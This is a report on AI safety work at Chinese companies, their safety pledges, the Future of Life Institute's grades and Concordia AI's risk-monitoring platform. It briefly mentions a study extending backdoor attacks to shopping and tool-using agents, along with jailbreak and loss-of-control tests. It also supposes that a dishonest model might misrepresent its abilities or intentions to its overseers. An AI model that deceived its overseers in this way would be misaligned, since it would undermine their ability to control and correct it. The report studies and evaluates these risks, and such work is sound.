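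Ant has since published research with universities, including a 2025 paper with Renmin University on aligning models to individual users' preferences. That work concerns customer satisfaction at least as much as safety. According to Concordia AI, Ant and Tsinghua published a five-layer security framework for the agent program OpenClaw in 2026. This is more directly relevant to safety, since an agent with access to someone's payment account can cause large financial losses.

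### Tencent's chapter on alignment

Tencent's January 2024 report had a full chapter on aligning large models with human values. It discussed research on scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise systems whose work is too difficult or extensive to check directly. It also noted the resources that OpenAI had committed to "superalignment". This shows that someone at Tencent was following the Western debate about advanced AI closely, but the description of OpenAI's investment was not a promise by Tencent to fund similar research.

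WeChat AI, part of Tencent, was already doing related technical work with Peking University. Their study extended backdoor attacks, an old security problem, to AI agents, and the attacks worked on both shopping agents and agents that use software tools. In autumn 2026, Tencent also reduced the hacking ability of one of its models, which affected users more directly than the chapter or the study did. These three examples show that people in different parts of the company were interested in safety, but they are too few to establish whether Tencent has a sustained research programme.

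### ByteDance: from unlearning to a safety department

ByteDance's Responsible AI team was more visible in frontier safety research. The Center for AI Safety listed the team's paper on unlearning among the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. The team also published another paper on unlearning and one on watermarks.

A simple form of unlearning runs ordinary training partly in reverse. Developers choose the model's weights *w* to minimise

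*L*ₖₑₑₚ(*w*) − α*L*ₑᵣₐₛₑ(*w*)

where *L*ₖₑₑₚ measures the model's errors on text it should still handle well, *L*ₑᵣₐₛₑ measures its errors on material it should forget, and α sets the balance. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at reproducing the unwanted material. If α is too large, the model may lose useful abilities too. Even a good balance does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone, since further training can sometimes bring it back.

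Unlearning can remove private data, copyrighted text or instructions for making weapons from a model without the cost of training a new one, so it appeals to a company's lawyers as well as its safety researchers.

In October 2026, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. The department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Seed's leader, Wu Yonghui. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the Responsible AI team and some staff who worked on chat models will move into it. The department will work on the safety of agents and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which go well beyond content safety.

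Seed plans to hire ten researchers at first, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reported a promise of computing power and other resources comparable to those of frontier model teams. Planned research includes automated attacks, tools for monitoring and explaining models' behaviour, and test environments for agents, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*.

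Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reported that The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, called Seed the first frontier AI laboratory in China with a separate department for safety and alignment. Even if this is right, other laboratories may do similar work under different names. The department's promised computing power and direct access to Seed's leader matter more, because they could let researchers test large models properly and argue for a delay. Staff and money have been committed to the department, but it has not yet published any results.

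It is also easy to confuse with the new "AI data and safety" department that ByteDance reportedly set up in August 2026 (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department*, 2026). That department mostly finds, generates, cleans and checks data for training models. KrASIA's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* traced it partly to a team of about 100 people, formed in 2023, that included some security and compliance staff. Counting that whole team as safety researchers would give a figure ten times the number Seed plans to hire.

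### Which papers count as Chinese?

Researchers based in the United States did most of ByteDance's unlearning research. Concordia AI included the team in its list of key groups but left it off the chart showing where in China the groups were. The term "Chinese authors" in Concordia AI's inclusion rule could refer to employer, location or nationality.

Microsoft Research Asia is an American company's laboratory in Beijing. Its researchers have proposed taking safety guidelines from a library and giving them to a model along with the user's request. Their work increases the number of people in China who understand alignment, but Microsoft can use it in American products.

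Microsoft's and ByteDance's were the only company laboratories on Concordia AI's list in May 2024. Microsoft's researchers were in China, while ByteDance's laboratory was Chinese-owned but had its researchers abroad. If Concordia AI had required both a Chinese owner and researchers in China, no company would have been on the list.

Joint papers affect how many papers are credited to companies and to universities more than they affect the national total. A paper with four authors from Peking University and one from WeChat AI is one Chinese paper, but if the university and the company each count it as a whole paper, adding their totals counts it twice. Dividing it by author gives the university 0.8 and the company 0.2, though this ignores who had the idea or paid for the computers. A doctoral student interning at a company may also list both institutions.

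Counting by location better shows how many people in China can do safety research or teach it to others, while counting by ownership better shows what Chinese companies choose to fund. The gap between the two counts may grow, since ByteDance was expanding its AI team in the United States in early 2026, according to The Star's *ByteDance building out artificial intelligence team in US* (2026), and the new safety department is hiring there too.

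### Research and compliance

Product compliance is the work a company does to get a service approved and keep it within the rules, such as filtering answers, checking training data and handling complaints. In February 2026, for instance, ByteDance promised stronger safeguards after complaints that its Seedance 2.0 video generator could copy protected works and people's likenesses. Published research gives outsiders a method or result to examine. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifier counts as both, since Alibaba published its design and test results and a company can use it to enforce content rules.

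The evidence for growth is clearer for compliance. By spring 2024, companies across China had registered at least 117 generative AI products and more than 900 "deep synthesis" algorithms, which generate or alter media. By mid-2025 the registry listed 3,739 tools, more than three times those two figures combined, though the lists may not cover quite the same things. New rules in 2026 also require companies to have AI ethics committees, and companies deal with the internet regulator weekly or even daily, according to The Cognitive Revolution. These facts describe the whole industry and do not show how much staff time any of the four companies spends on compliance.

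Published research by companies is probably growing too, but from a small base. Companies, including foreign-owned laboratories, rose only from 18% (two of 11) of the groups on Concordia AI's list of key groups in May 2024 to 21% (five of 24) that December. Most of the added groups came from elsewhere, mainly universities.

Neither measure captures everything that happens inside a company. Labenz heard that a large Chinese technology company, which he did not name, uses an AI agent to read American discussions of AI safety and report on them every day. The company's staff may be thinking hard about loss of control, or may simply want to know what their competitors are doing.

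## Company pledges, safety disclosures and independent tests

Chinese AI companies have made two main sets of safety promises. Zhipu AI joined the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and two other start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. In December 2024, 17 companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry association. Outside organisations have since checked what the companies publish and tested how their models behave. The Chinese companies trail the best American ones in both disclosure and test results, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which companies and products one compares.

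### Two sets of promises

Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a risk intolerable, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each signatory also promised not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

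Most of China's leading developers signed the Chinese commitments. Concordia AI names DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek among the 17, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds Tencent. The companies agreed to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and in particular to:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test models rigorously, for example by having staff attack them
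- strengthen data security
- make AI software and hardware more secure
- become more transparent and allow outside oversight
- advance frontier safety research, particularly on agents and robots

These duties emphasize thresholds less than the Seoul commitments do. A company could set up a safety team and run many tests without deciding in advance which result would stop a release.

Neither set of commitments is legally binding. But CAICT, the government-linked testing institute, followed up on the Chinese set by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for testing. Concordia AI took this as a sign of serious intent. The reports may help companies learn from one another, but outsiders can judge only what the companies make public.

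The promise to test models also doesn't specify what to test for. China Media Project describes a set of sample questions sold as a supplement to the national safety standard. A body involved in drafting the standard helped write them. Some test whether a model will identify human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, or academic research as a possible form of extremism. A company could use such questions and truthfully report that it had tested its model for safety.

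Companies restated the commitments at WAIC in July 2025, this time under CnAISDA's name and with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. Its absence is hard to interpret, since it may have seen little need to repeat a promise it had already made. It had not stopped all safety work, because it published its safety evaluation of R1 two months later.

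### The missing frameworks

According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them as of October 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies, none of them Chinese.

The record had not improved by the following summer. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies, used evidence up to 3 June 2026 and found no published framework from Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Nathan Labenz, reporting for The Cognitive Revolution on his visit to China that July, also called the unfulfilled Seoul commitments a real failure. Zhipu has helped Concordia AI write a framework for open models, but it offers general guidance for developers and does not set thresholds for Zhipu itself.

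Western companies that did publish frameworks often made them vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them and found it difficult to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its commitments. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would score 54%. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line.

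Even a weak published framework is better than none, because outsiders could notice these retreats only by comparing new versions with old ones.

### What Chinese companies disclose

More Chinese companies have published test results than have published a framework, which is a bigger step. Concordia AI reviewed ten Chinese companies for the 2026 edition of its annual report and found that five had published a safety evaluation with a recent model, though not with every release, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Without an earlier count of the same companies, this figure does not show whether disclosure has improved.

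A count of the companies that publish evaluations shows little about what they tested. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm, and access for independent testers before release. A company can publish refusal rates for insults and illegal requests and still do badly on all three.

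Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* pointed to the stock-market filings of Zhipu and MiniMax as a new way to see how Chinese developers talk about safety. Such filings are more trustworthy than voluntary pledges in one respect, because companies can face penalties for misleading investors. However, a prospectus mainly covers risks to the business, such as fines and lawsuits, and may mention a danger to the public only if that danger could also cost the company money.

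### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute's July 2026 index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff gathered the evidence, and seven outside experts graded it, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi, who directs Beijing-AISI. Each reviewer graded areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each area and then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

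| Company | Overall | Previous grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu AI | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
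| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | None | F | F | F | D- |

The two remaining areas are governance and existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. In governance, Alibaba received a D- and the other two Chinese companies an F. All three Chinese companies failed existential safety, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral, and no company scored higher than a D+ in that area.

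Zhipu's and DeepSeek's grades have both dropped since the winter of 2025. The reviewers nonetheless found Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers and credited it with some useful incident-response arrangements. They praised Alibaba for better benchmark results than they had expected and for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency toward misaligned behavior. The review covered evidence only up to two months before Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons, a decision that might have helped its grade.

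Much of the index measures what companies write down and whom they report to. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing cover whether a company takes part in a G7 reporting scheme, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments or the institute's own survey, or backs a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until it is safe. China is not in the G7, and a Chinese company with few European customers has little reason to sign an EU code. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) listed Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral among those that did not respond.

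The institute tried to make the comparison fairer by explaining the relevant Chinese rules to its reviewers. It also concedes that it is hard to tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. The overall grade is therefore a better measure of how far outsiders can hold a company to account than of how safe its models are.

The "Current harms" area comes closest to measuring the models themselves. It includes four groups of safety benchmarks, as well as watermarks, privacy, military use and how well safeguards survive retraining. Zhipu and Alibaba did much better here than in any other area and finished ahead of Meta and xAI.

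### How Concordia AI's risk monitor works

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models directly, so a company cannot improve its results by publishing reassuring documents. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers and four risk areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. By mid-2026, the platform covered 47 models and had added manipulation as a fifth area, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

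Concordia AI uses two groups of tests in each area. Capability tests measure abilities that could contribute to harm, such as exploiting a software flaw or finding the mistake in a biological protocol. Safety tests measure behavior such as refusing dangerous requests, resisting jailbreaks and answering honestly. Each group produces a score, and a risk index combines the two, rising with capability and falling with safety.

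This means that risk can rise even while safeguards improve. Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is the capability score, *S* is the safety score, both run from 0 to 100, and the index is

risk = *C* × (1 − *S*/100)

A model with a capability of 20 and a safety score of 60 has a risk of 8. A successor with a capability of 75 and a safety score of 70 has a risk of 22.5, nearly three times as high.

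Concordia AI's summary of the first report, *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, shows how uneven safeguards were in 2025:

| Test | What it measures | Models scoring above 80 | Weak results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% | 35% of models below 50 |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% | 35% below 20 |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry questions | 30% | 25% below 40 |
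| StrongReject | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% | 20% below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models | 30% below 50 |

The two biology tests gave different results, so a model's safety score depends a good deal on which tests Concordia AI includes. The honesty test is a proxy for how easily a model can be controlled, which is harder to measure. A dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions, making it harder to control, but an honest answer in a test does not prove that a model would accept correction or shutdown.

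Models' capabilities rose quickly over the same period. In one year, the best score on a test of exploiting software flaws went from 55.4 to 91.7, and four models did better than human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols. The highest risk index recorded for any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Because a record high can never fall, these figures track the riskiest models and are a poor guide to typical ones. The risk indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the period and then fell in every area except loss of control. By contrast, the biology risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models increased steeply.

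### The results of 2026

In May, Concordia AI announced that the report for the first quarter of 2026 had found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A plausible reason is that misuse is easier to train against. Developers can collect requests for poisons and malicious code and teach a model to refuse them, whereas a model that misleads its overseers may give no obvious sign in any single answer. Chinese developers also have official pass marks for refusals but none for deception.

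Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July. In its 12 August update, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The rise fits the rapid growth in hacking ability that Zhipu reported for GLM-5.3 that month. But version 2.0 may use different tests or calculate its index differently, which could account for part of the rise. Running the old version on the new models, or the new version on the old ones, would show how much of the rise came from the models.

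Concordia AI has commercial ties to Chinese companies, but its results do not seem to favor them. In 2025 it found that the Claude and GPT families had consistently low risk in every area and were the only ones to score above 80 throughout the jailbreak tests.

### How far are Chinese models behind?

Labenz looked at the 2026 version of the monitor and concluded that Chinese models and services still had weaker safeguards than the leading American ones. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American research organisation that studies jailbreaks, similarly found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were easier, and Chinese models were easier still.

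Labenz also argued on The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI and Anthropic are responsible for most of the American lead, and that "a lot of the safety differential" would disappear without them. Because Anthropic sponsors the podcast, the claim is worth checking against other evidence, such as the Future of Life Institute's grades. The first column below averages the overall scores. The second converts the letter grades for current harms back into points, and is less precise because the letters are rounded.

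| Group | Overall score | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Five American companies | 1.78 | About 1.5 |
| The same without Anthropic and OpenAI | 1.33 | About 0.9 |
| Three Chinese companies | 0.74 | About 1.4 |

Leaving out Anthropic and OpenAI closes about 44% of the gap in overall scores between the American and Chinese companies. Much of the remaining gap is due to Google DeepMind, since Meta and xAI average only 0.99. On current harms, the Chinese companies score nearly as well as all five American ones and clearly better than the remaining three. Labenz's claim therefore holds up well for current harms, the area closest to the models' behaviour, but only partly for the whole index. Gleave's ranking is a reason not to extend the claim further, because he found Chinese models easier to jailbreak than Gemini and Grok as well.

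Concordia AI's 2025 results give little support to the idea that openness explains some of the gap. Many of the leading Chinese models are open, while people use Claude and the main GPT models through paid services, but open and closed models had similar safety scores in most areas. The exception was biology, where open models scored notably lower.

Concordia AI's safety scores measure models as released, before anyone has retrained them, so two models can have the same score without being equally dangerous. A comparison of worst cases would have to include an attempt to retrain the open models, which would probably widen the gap between open and closed models.

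A test of a model can also leave out the filters around it. Chinese rules apply mainly to the service a company offers, and Labenz described systems that monitor a conversation and cut it off when it becomes dangerous. Such a service may be considerably safer than the model inside it. If researchers test an American model through its developer's paid interface and a Chinese one from downloaded weights, the American model may be tested with filters that the Chinese one lacks. Testing each model with and without its usual filters would solve this problem.

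Whether the filters matter depends on the user. A person in a mental health crisis is very unlikely to run one of the largest models at home, since some have about a trillion parameters, so tests for that danger should use the company's online service. A criminal group, however, can rent the computers it needs and run the weights without any filter. Chinese filters also may not always work, since DeepSeek's own website gave instructions for weapons in an informal test in 2025.

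### Is setting standards the government's job?

Labenz's best guess is that the frameworks are missing because Chinese companies and officials both regard setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. If so, the Future of Life Institute is looking in the wrong place by searching company websites for thresholds.

The Chinese government held back chatbots for about six months in 2023 while it wrote the rules, according to The Cognitive Revolution, and a chatbot offered to the public now needs a provincial review followed by a national one. CAICT scheduled a new round of its safety tests for June and July 2026, ChinAI reported.

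The institute's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings owed more to regulation than to the companies' own leadership on safety. But they called relying entirely on government guidance for the most advanced systems "complete passivity".

There are also signs that the government would not object to companies publishing safety frameworks. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to do so when they signed the Seoul commitments. When CAICT, a government-linked body, followed up on the Chinese commitments, it encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples, according to Concordia AI. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has also published a framework. Deference to the government may well explain why companies feel no urgency, but it is a poor excuse for breaking a promise that CAICT was encouraging them to keep.

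The division of labour also works only where the government has set a standard. For severe risks from open models, the government has left most of the decision to companies. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

Labenz thinks officials are comfortable partly because they believe they could withdraw a model from use in China. They could press cloud companies to stop offering it, remove it from download sites and perhaps find unregistered operators by their electricity use. No other government has this much control, so copies abroad would remain in use, and a biological attack that began with one of them could still reach China.

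Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that the government may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) to balance the benefits of open models against their security risks. If the tiers specify which dangerous abilities rule out an open release, the government will have set the kind of threshold that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to set for themselves.
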